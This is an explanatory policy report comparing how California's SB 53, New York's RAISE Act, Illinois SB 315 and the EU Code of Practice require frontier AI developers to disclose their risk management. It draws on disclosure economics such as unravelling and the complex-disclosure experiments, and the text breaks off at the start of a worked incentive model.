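# Categorical and Operational Transparency Requirements for Frontier AI Developers

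## What frontier developers disclose, and two ways of requiring it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require these companies to disclose how they manage severe risks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. The European Union also has rules. The state laws define frontier developers by computing power. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million face heavier duties. The laws address catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could cause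 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, because a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without human supervision or escapes its developer's control.

Developers disclose what they do about such risks in three kinds of document. A model card or system card accompanies a particular model and describes its purpose, how the developer tested it and the safeguards applied to it. A safety framework is a standing policy that explains to outsiders how the developer will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Developers send an incident report to a government after something has gone wrong, so that officials can respond and look for patterns across companies.

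*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change between versions, breaks a framework into a capability threshold, an evaluation to find out whether a model has crossed it, and a consequence if it has. A system card should then report how one model did in those evaluations at one point in time, and an incident report covers what the evaluations or the safeguards missed. Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI).

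### The case for disclosure

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, and asked a group of academics how the state should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI developers know more about what their models can do and what could go wrong than the officials who might regulate them. Without that knowledge, a government cannot properly vet the AI systems it buys, cannot tell whether current safety practice leaves a gap that needs a law, and has trouble deciding where to use its limited enforcement staff. Companies were also disclosing little voluntarily. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they make public, they averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce those risks.

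The historical argument draws on the tobacco and oil industries. Cigarette makers confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies. They conclude from these cases that regulators acted late and on worse evidence than the companies already had.

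They also conclude from them that disclosure is not enough, because a company that controls the evidence can distort it. So they pair it with independent checking, under the slogan "trust but verify". The phrase comes from arms control. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts that Ronald Reagan used it to stress the need for evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union were keeping their agreements. In the AI version, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it (the trust), and government bodies and outside evaluators test the companies' claims (the verification). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reads SB 53 in these terms and adds that lawmakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. A law that generates evidence is meant to ease that dilemma.

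Bommasani and colleagues concede that the argument has a weakness. Developers know more than governments do, but they do not fully understand their own models, and a company cannot disclose the result of a test that nobody ran. Critics also worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish information instead of changing their conduct. How serious either objection is depends on exactly what the law requires companies to disclose, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53.

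### Categorical and operational requirements

A **categorical requirement** is a disclosure duty that a developer can meet by addressing a listed topic, however generally. An **operational requirement** is one that a developer can meet only with facts specific enough for an outsider to check, such as thresholds, tests, results, decisions and dates. An outsider is anyone not on the developer's staff, including readers, customers, testing laboratories and regulators.

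"Categorical" and "operational" are labels for two ends of a scale, not statutory terms. Real provisions fall in between, and one statute can contain both kinds. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, the core of SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they "approach" ten topics, which is close to the categorical end. It also requires them to state each model's release date, which anyone can check but which doesn't indicate how dangerous the model is.

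The idea of checkable claims is older than these laws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* called a claim verifiable if it is "sufficiently precise to be falsifiable", and gave examples of promises that an AI company might make. An investigator can check the promise "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" against the company's conduct if the protocols are available, but a promise to act in line with society's interests gives the investigator very little to check.

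Published safety frameworks contain both categorical and operational wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews all twelve. On protecting its models from theft, xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" without giving details. Amazon spent nearly three pages on the subject and named its encryption standards, including AES-256 GCM. Both companies were answering the same broad call for a framework, so the difference was largely their own choice. The labels "categorical" and "operational" should therefore be applied to the requirement rather than the published document. A developer can answer a categorical requirement with exact facts, so a detailed framework doesn't prove that a law required the detail.

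Small edits can move a sentence along the scale. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with 2020–2024. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version gave no multiple and referred only to "historical rates". A reader who measured a speed-up of 2.5x could have argued from the old wording that the threshold had been met, but would now have to debate what "substantially" means. The choice of verb matters too. Zhu grades commitments from "must" down to "may", and a developer that says it "may" run a precisely described test breaks no promise if it never runs it.

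### What detail should not be confused with

Four other properties of a disclosure tend to get mixed up with detail, and a law can have any of them without it.

A standardised format lets readers compare companies, but it doesn't ensure that the disclosures are specific. A developer can fill a box marked "safeguards" with "appropriate measures" as easily as with a failure rate. It can also give exact results in free prose. Standardised and objective reporting are therefore separate requirements, although the findings at the start of SB 53 group them together in calling for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

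Who receives the information is also a separate choice. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list specific information that companies should disclose about models they use internally, often to automate AI research: what the models can do, how staff use them, the safeguards and the governance. The list is meant for both public system cards and private reports to regulators, so an operational requirement can produce a report that the public never sees. Bommasani and colleagues often favour publication, arguing that journalists, academics and citizens tend to notice harms first, but accept a narrower audience for some information.

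Detailed disclosures are easier to check, but they still need checking, because a precise number may be wrong or invented. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests that, for disclosures about training data, the push to verify may have to come from outside government, from consumers, data workers or data vendors who know that a company has reported something false. Some laws also require audits, which depend on detail too, because an auditor who has to confirm that safeguards are "appropriate" must first decide what counts as appropriate.

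The last confusion is the opposite one, mistaking a detailed regime for a vague one. A restaurant's letter grade is a single character, but it summarizes operational data if an inspector reached it by deducting points for listed faults on a known date. An owner who scored a C and posts an A has then posted something demonstrably false. The same is true of a developer that reports a model as "High" capability, as long as a checker can see the threshold for "High" and the test results. If a company calls its own model "low risk" without a scoring rule, the label resembles a grade, but a checker has nothing to test it against.

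### A worked pair of statements

Suppose a law tells developers to describe how they apply safeguards against biological misuse. An invented company could comply with this:

> We apply appropriate safeguards to reduce the risk that our models help people make biological weapons. We review these safeguards regularly and consult outside experts where appropriate.

Now suppose the law tells developers to state what test they ran, when, with what result, what limit they had set for release and what they decided. The same company would need something more like this:

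> Between 2 and 13 March 2026, Laboratory L made 1,000 attempts to get Model M to explain how to make a listed pathogen. Of these, 23 succeeded, which is above the limit of 10 in our safety framework. We moved the release from 20 March to 10 April and added a second filter on the model's answers. Laboratory L then repeated the test, and we released Model M after 6 attempts succeeded, which is within the limit.

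The table takes the two statements apart, claim by claim.

| Claim | Could an outsider show it to be false? |
|---|---|
| **Categorical statement** | |
| Safeguards exist | Only in the extreme case where there are none |
| They are appropriate | No: the company has given no standard |
| They reduce the risk | Barely: any reduction, from any starting point, would do |
| The company reviews them regularly | No, unless someone inside reveals that no review ever took place |
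| It consults experts where appropriate | No: consulting nobody is consistent with the claim |
| **Operational statement** | |
| Laboratory L made 1,000 attempts on those dates and 23 succeeded | Yes: Laboratory L, from its records |
| The framework sets a limit of 10 | Yes: anyone who opens the framework |
| The company had planned to release on 20 March | Yes, but only someone who knew the plan, such as a business customer |
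| It released the model on 10 April | Yes: any user |
| It added a second filter | Yes, given access to the system before and after |
| Laboratory L repeated the test and 6 attempts succeeded | Yes: Laboratory L; other researchers could cast doubt by breaking the safeguards far more often |

Somebody could contradict the company on each of the six claims in the operational statement, although an ordinary reader could settle only two of them alone. Laboratory L, for example, would have to be willing and free to speak. The statement's precision does not make Model M safe. Six successes in a thousand may be too many when the subject is a pathogen, and the limit of 10 may have no good reasoning behind it. But the reader now has a number to object to. The two sentences of the categorical statement would read the same whether the company had excellent safeguards or almost none.

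The operational statement is also more exact than current practice. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks set a measurable threshold for how well safeguards must work, such as a rule that jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) must succeed less than 1% of the time.

### What counts as a change in safety behaviour

A disclosure rule works if it changes what developers do, beyond making them publish longer documents. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may tighten its internal processes while simplifying its public text, or do the reverse. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* borrows a more useful definition of responsible conduct: testing systems during development, assessing their effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project that does not meet safety standards.

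Safety behaviour means running tests, adding safeguards, delaying releases and reporting incidents, all of which a developer can do more or less of. In the worked pair, the laboratory's test, the second filter and the three-week delay count, but writing two sentences about them does not. A law can be credited with such behaviour only if the company would not have done it otherwise, which is usually the hard part to establish.

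Each of the four can mislead. A developer can run more tests and ignore the results, or add an ineffective filter. Delays have many causes. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research institute GovAI, notes that companies have sometimes held models back from those markets or never released them there. A late launch there is weak evidence of caution unless the developer used the time to test or repair something. Incident reports are the most awkward case because reporting is itself a disclosure. It counts as safety behaviour because it gives officials and other companies a chance to act before the same failure recurs. But a rise in reports after a new law might mean more accidents or less concealment, and the count alone doesn't show which.

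## How the laws word the duty to disclose

Three state laws and one European code set the main disclosure duties for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for its audit provisions.

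The European text is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | "Describes in detail how" it "handles" the same ten | Covers the same main subjects | Sets measurable risk tiers and the safeguards for each |
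| **Report on a model** | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Same as California | Summaries of risk assessments | Detailed results and the reasons for release |
| **Main audience** | Public | Public | Public | The Commission's AI Office |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
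| **Place on the scale** | Mostly categorical | Mostly categorical, with a demand for detail | Mostly categorical, plus an audit | Mostly operational |

### The framework clause

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics: recognised standards, capability thresholds, safeguards, the review before a model's release, outside assessors, updates to the framework, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. A company has to explain how it approaches defining thresholds, but the clause doesn't plainly require it to publish them. The clause also doesn't require a failure rate for any safeguard or the name of any outside assessor.

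The more operational duties concern maintaining the framework. The developer must review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification, so a sentence saying that the change reflects current science might be enough.

New York's amended RAISE Act covers the same ten topics in almost the same words, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum chart, suggests that the change of verb may make no practical difference, although "handles" hints a little more at what a company actually does. The chart's quotation of the New York clause omits "in detail", which probably matters more than the verb. Both states penalise a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document.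 New York's attorney general could argue that a vague framework does not comply because it lacks detail, while in California the same argument would have to rest on the word "describes".

The RAISE Act does not define "in detail", but it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could make a categorical requirement operational without a new statute, for instance by listing the test results a report must contain. California has no real equivalent. Its Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of who the law covers, but only the legislature can adopt them.

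Illinois built on both models. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, describes a framework that addresses risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, governance, third-party evaluations and internal use. DLA Piper finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, and says Illinois legislators generally chose the more robust version where California and New York differed. The main new requirement is an annual independent audit of compliance with the framework section, starting in 2028.

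AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a good reason to let companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but a weaker reason to let them describe those choices vaguely, since a company can update an exact figure as easily as a general statement.

### The report on each model

The states also require a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. In California and New York, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

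Large developers must add "summaries" of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under their frameworks. These summaries sit near the middle of the scale. A company must report something about its results, so a statement of principle isn't enough. But neither statute specifies whether a summary must be a table of scores or can be one sentence concluding that the model poses no catastrophic risk.

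Gluck also points out that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. The reports cover assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework, so a developer whose framework calls for little assessment may have little to report.

For models that a company uses internally, both laws require it to send state officials a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies the other schedule, while in New York the state office must agree to it.

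The most exact disclosure clause in New York's Act concerns ownership, and the Act has no comparably precise requirement to disclose what a model can do. A large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. If the company is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

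### What SB 53 lost between July and September 2025

SB 53 started as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 its author, Senator Scott Wiener, proposed adding transparency duties for frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), analysed a draft that was much more operational than the eventual law. The table compares that draft, including the committee's July changes, with the law.

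| Subject | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing document | Describe nine items "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics |
| Assessments of a new model | Publish the results and the steps taken on each identified risk | Publish summaries |
| Outside assessors | State when and how much access they had, whether they were independent and what limits the developer placed on them | Summarise the extent of their involvement |
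| Repeatability | State how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No such duty |
| Release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Publish the reasoning, the decision process and the limits of the assessments | Describe in the framework how reviews form part of release decisions |
| Internal use | Publish the risk assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
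| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

The July draft would have required a company to disclose much of what the invented developer of Model M disclosed in the previous section, including who ran the tests, what they found and why the company went ahead with the release. The enacted law, SB 53, covers most of the same subjects but leaves out many of the facts the draft required. For example, the draft would have required a company that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to explain that decision. SB 53 requires the company to describe its general approach to such decisions, and the description can stay the same from one model to the next.

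Some changes made the bill stricter. The July draft required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols, while the enacted law also explicitly requires them to "comply with" the framework. The casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 people to 50. The July draft was not a licensing scheme. In both of its analyses, the committee said the bill prescribed no particular standards and simply required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

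According to the committee's September analysis, the cuts were meant to address the concerns of the bill's opponents. The best evidence about the level of detail is a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, three trade groups that opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. They wrote that they appreciated amendments to "change the level of detail required of the AI Safety Framework" and the switch to summaries in transparency reports. Winshell (2025) likewise reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after lobbying by the tech industry.

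The letter shows that the trade groups welcomed less detail, but not that they drafted or requested each amendment. They also didn't get everything they wanted. They objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can also build dangerous models. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error.

Anthropic supported the September version of the bill. In its letter to the committee, the company praised disclosure as an alternative to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that across the states the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored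 industry practice became law.

If a company already publishes a framework and system cards, a duty to publish them may not cause it to run extra tests, which makes it harder to attribute new safety behaviour to the laws. The duty may, however, stop the company from publishing less later. Anthropic warned that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

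### New York's discarded test records

The RAISE Act moved further along the scale than SB 53 did. An early version of the bill, S6953-A, required each large developer to write a "safety and security protocol" detailed enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. This is almost a definition of an operational requirement. The same version included an annual independent audit.

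The legislature removed both provisions before it passed the bill in June 2025. CSIS reports that the third-party obligation had faced fierce opposition. The version that passed, S6953-B, replaced the "readily ascertain" clause with a vaguer one about enabling the developer or a third party to comply with the Act.

The June text still contained a strong operational duty. Developers had to record the specific tests they used and the results, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep these records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. The duty applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and it did not require developers to publish the records. The bill let state officials demand access to the safety protocol, but not to the test records. Even so, a company that misreported a test would have had to either keep the evidence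 of its misreporting or break the law again by not keeping it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The New Frontier*, the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York's law into line with California's. It replaced the June text with the present one. The amendment removed the requirement for replicable test records and the ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It added the requirement for a transparency report at each model release.

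### The EU Code of Practice

The European Code requires more exact information than any of the state laws, but most of it goes to a regulator. The Code also covers more companies, because the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models and that its rules extend to harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

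A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter must write a framework with measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do. In the framework, the company must justify its criteria for accepting a risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also state who in the company is responsible for which risks.

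The company then sends the AI Office a report on each model. The report must give detailed reasons for judging the risks acceptable and identify conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It includes evaluation results and samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. The Code lets companies choose their own tiers and doesn't set a maximum failure rate for safeguards. But an official who receives a complete report should be able to tell what the company tested, what it found and why it went ahead.

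The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish summarised versions of the framework and the model report, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. A company could therefore satisfy the Code while publishing little more than SB 53 requires.

Signing the Code is optional. Meta declined to sign when it came out in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign must still meet the AI Act's duties and show the Commission how it does so. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

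### Redactions, promises and false statements

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have the same redaction clause. A developer may redact text when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The trade groups objected even to this, arguing that California should not require companies to disclose confidential information in the first place.

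Officials have no express right to see redacted material. New York's June 2025 text would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read the safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them, but the March amendment removed this power. DLA Piper finds no provision in the Illinois law giving a state body an explicit right to unredacted audit reports.

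Companies may seldom need to redact a summary, because they can leave a test result out instead. Readers can see a redaction, and the company has to explain it. The redaction clause doesn't apply to a result the company leaves out, and nobody outside the company can see that it is missing. The omission breaks the law only if it makes the summary materially misleading or so incomplete that it no longer counts as a summary of the results.

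All three state laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and in California and New York the attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. A developer's voluntary promises thus become legal duties, which are only as exact as the wording of the promises. If a framework rules out releasing a model that scores above a stated level on a test, the attorney general can check whether the developer released one that did, but no such check is possible if the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

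A developer that wants to limit its legal risk therefore has a reason to write the vaguer promise, and SB 53's "approaches" wording allows this. It can also revise an inconvenient commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may learn of the change only after the developer has acted on it.

California and New York also forbid all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The July draft of SB 53 had no such exception.

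The exception protects a developer only if its statement was both honest and reasonable. Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and the test behind the figure turns out to have a hidden flaw. An honest developer that had checked the test with ordinary care would probably be protected. One that sincerely believed the figure but had ignored its own engineers' warnings might not be, because its belief was unreasonable. New York's June text was narrower in that it applied only to a developer that "knowingly" misled, but broader in that it expressly covered omissions.

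The ban has more force where the disclosure is operational, because a prosecutor could test a figure such as 99% against the company's records.

### Maximum penalties

A large frontier developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that. New York and Illinois allow the same amount for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Fines for several violations could add up, but a single fine is unlikely to trouble the largest companies. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $15 million for a company with revenue of $500 million, and it rises with turnover.

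Earlier American proposals set much higher limits on fines. New York's June 2025 text allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the California committee, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed first-offence fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat offences.

The fines in California and New York apply only to large developers, even though smaller frontier developers must also publish basic transparency reports and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

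### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could replace all of this with a single national law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but dropped the proposal. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts two failed legislative attempts to override state AI policy by April 2026.

President Trump has pursued the same aim through the executive branch. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on courts and funding agencies. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch federal law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

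Supporters of a federal override argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute's response to a framework proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, calls such a patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating, and says any federal AI framework must pre-empt state law. The complaint is weaker for frontier disclosure than for AI regulation in general, because the three state laws are so alike. DLA Piper sees them as an emerging de facto national standard. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the Illinois one and called the process a kind of reverse federalism.

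A federal law would not necessarily be weaker than the state laws. A bipartisan pair of legislators has circulated a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" that would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed organisations to audit them, which California and New York do not require. A federal law's effect on disclosure would depend on whether it required developers to disclose thresholds and results, or only repeated the state laws' general wording, such as "approaches" and "summaries".

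As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no such law, and the state laws stand. The November midterm elections have somewhat changed the prospects for a federal law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports interest in heavier regulation among members of the new Congress, but notes that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, although the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

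## How a disclosure rule can change what a firm does

A law that makes a company publish information doesn't require it to be safer, but publication could still improve its conduct. The standard account of how this could happen comes from *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) and *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007). Both compare eight American disclosure regimes, including company accounts, pollution reports and the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows.

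### The chain from disclosure to conduct

Applied to a frontier developer, the chain has six steps:

1. A law requires the developer to disclose something.
2. New information reaches an audience, such as customers, investors or officials.
3. Members of the audience take the information into account.
4. They act differently because of it, for example by buying another company's model.
5. The developer notices and works out why.
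6. The developer changes what it does.

Fung and colleagues distinguish a disclosure regime that has effects from one that is effective. If shoppers read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have had an effect without reducing the shoppers' risk of heart disease. A regime is effective only if the firm's response at step 6 serves the law's purpose.

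A disclosure rule can change what a firm does only if the information fits into decisions that the audience and the firm already make. The audience must find the information valuable, understand it and get it in time, and the firm must be able to see how the audience reacts and care about that reaction. US employers must post data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but in one study workers understood only about 60% of the content. Large employers must give sixty days' notice of a plant closure, but by the time they give notice they have already decided to close the plant.

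The states' transparency reports have a similar timing problem. They come out with the model, so readers can influence only later releases. But firms sometimes change course before readers can react. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) recounts that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures became public, and that food companies launched healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. Those firms expected to publish figures that might embarrass them. A categorical requirement lets a developer choose its own words, so the developer has much less to fear from publication and less reason to act early.

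Fung and colleagues rated three of the eight regimes highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. Regimes whose information fitted better into decisions generally got higher ratings. This supports the theory somewhat, although the same people judged both fit and effectiveness, using other researchers' studies to judge effectiveness.

### Who could respond to a frontier developer

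*The Use and Misuse of Disclosure* (Dalley, 2006) finds that, outside financial markets, it is often unclear how a disclosure scheme is supposed to work. The same criticism can be made of the AI laws, because a safety framework has many possible readers and most of them have no obvious decision to make with it. The table gives a judgement on eight ways a disclosure could affect a developer.

| Channel | Does it exist for frontier AI? | Detail it needs |
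|---|---|---|
| Customers | Partly: they can switch models, but others would bear most of the harm | A simple comparison between models |
| Investors | Weakly: safety matters to them if it affects lawsuits, sales or market access | Facts that bear on future losses |
| Employees | Yes: they can object, resign or alert officials | Claims they can compare with what they see at work |
| Press | Yes | A result, a change or a broken promise |
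| Regulators | Yes, with more power in the EU than in the states | Methods, results and reasons for release |
| Courts | Yes, mainly through state attorneys general | An exact promise or factual claim |
| Rival firms | Yes | Methods precise enough to copy or test |
| The firm's own managers | Yes | Enough that somebody must measure or decide something |

Restaurant grades work mainly through customers, because a diner who avoids a dirty kitchen protects their own health. A business that buys access to a model with weak safeguards against biological misuse bears almost none of the extra risk. In that respect frontier AI is more like factory pollution, where Fung and colleagues found that disclosed data had little bearing on most people's individual decisions. A business might still avoid the model if it takes weak safeguards as a sign of careless engineering.

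Disclosure can change what a firm does even if only a small expert audience reads it, as long as that audience controls something the firm needs. American banks must disclose their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers look at the figures, but community groups have used them to build cases against particular banks, and regulators have considered them when a bank asked for permission to merge. Banks tended to improve their lending before applying to merge. A statement that a bank "approaches lending fairly" would have given the groups no evidence for their cases.

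The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model gives it comparable leverage over frontier developers. The state attorneys general have less, because a developer doesn't need their approval to release a model.

Employees and journalists can use disclosures with much less detail. A researcher who knows that their company never ran a test can contradict its claim that it did. Journalists need a figure they can interpret. When factories began to report toxic releases in pounds, many journalists treated the totals as a ranking of health risks, and some companies then managed their waste by weight rather than by its danger to the public.

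Disclosure could strengthen or weaken rivals' safeguards. A developer that reads an exact account of another's safeguards might copy them, or might find that its own are stricter and relax them.

### Unravelling, and why silence does not expose bad firms

Some argue that disclosure doesn't need a law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, good firms will disclose their quality voluntarily until only the worst stay silent, a process economists call unravelling.

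Suppose ten developers each have a different safety score from 1 to 10, and each can prove its score at no cost. If all ten stay silent, the audience assumes that each has the average score, 5.5. Those scoring 6 to 10 do better by publishing. The audience now knows that a silent developer scores between 1 and 5, and assumes 3, so those scoring 4 and 5 publish too. The assumed score falls to 2, so the developer scoring 3 publishes, and then the one scoring 2 does the same. Only the lowest-scoring developer is still silent, so the audience can infer that its score is 1.

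The argument holds only if developers know their own scores, can prove them cheaply and credibly, and face an audience that assumes the worst about silence. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why sellers often fail to disclose in practice. Reasons include the cost of disclosure, strategic motives for staying quiet, and the possibility that a seller prefers not to learn its own quality. The last reason is serious for AI because an audience that hears nothing about a dangerous capability can't tell whether the developer got a bad test result or never ran the test.

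Audiences are also too trusting of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which a sender who knew a secret number could reveal it or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed it. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they played repeatedly and learned the true number after each round. With that feedback, senders moved towards full disclosure. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. Few people will get such feedback about catastrophic AI risks, because the events are rare and a developer with poor safeguards may go years without one.

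A categorical requirement can make it even harder to tell when a developer has nothing good to report. If every developer must address every topic, that developer will write a general paragraph that looks much like everyone else's instead of leaving a revealing gap.

Even compulsory, truthful and exact disclosure can fail if the firm controls how hard it is to read. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested this with 294 people over 30 rounds. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could send it either as a single number or as a string of up to twenty numbers that added up to it. A receiver then had 60 seconds to guess the total. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

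When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% of senders reported it as a sum of at least fifteen numbers. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72% used five or fewer. Receivers guessed 1.2 too high on average when the number was 1, and 0.4 too low when it was 10. Senders benefited from hiding low and middling numbers in long sums, and continued to do so even though both players saw the true number after every round. If receivers had assumed the worst about long sums, unravelling would have pushed almost every sender towards the simple report.

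The receivers mostly knew that senders used long sums to hide bad news. Jin and colleagues concluded from the participants' stated beliefs that receivers were overconfident in their arithmetic. In the abstract of the published version of *Complex Disclosure*, they write more cautiously that either overconfidence or naivety about the senders' strategy could explain the mistakes.

The participants were mostly students doing arithmetic under time pressure, and a regulator has more time and better tools. But even professionals may rationally ignore complicated disclosures, according to the University of South Florida's *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026). An operational requirement therefore needs some limit on how firms present information, or at least a reader whose job is to do the calculations.

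### A worked model of the incentive to improve

A simple model shows how much the form of disclosure can matter. Each developer has a true safety quality *q*, measured in points, that the audience can't see. The audience knows only that *q* follows a bell curve across developers, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, so about two thirds of developers fall between 40 and 60.

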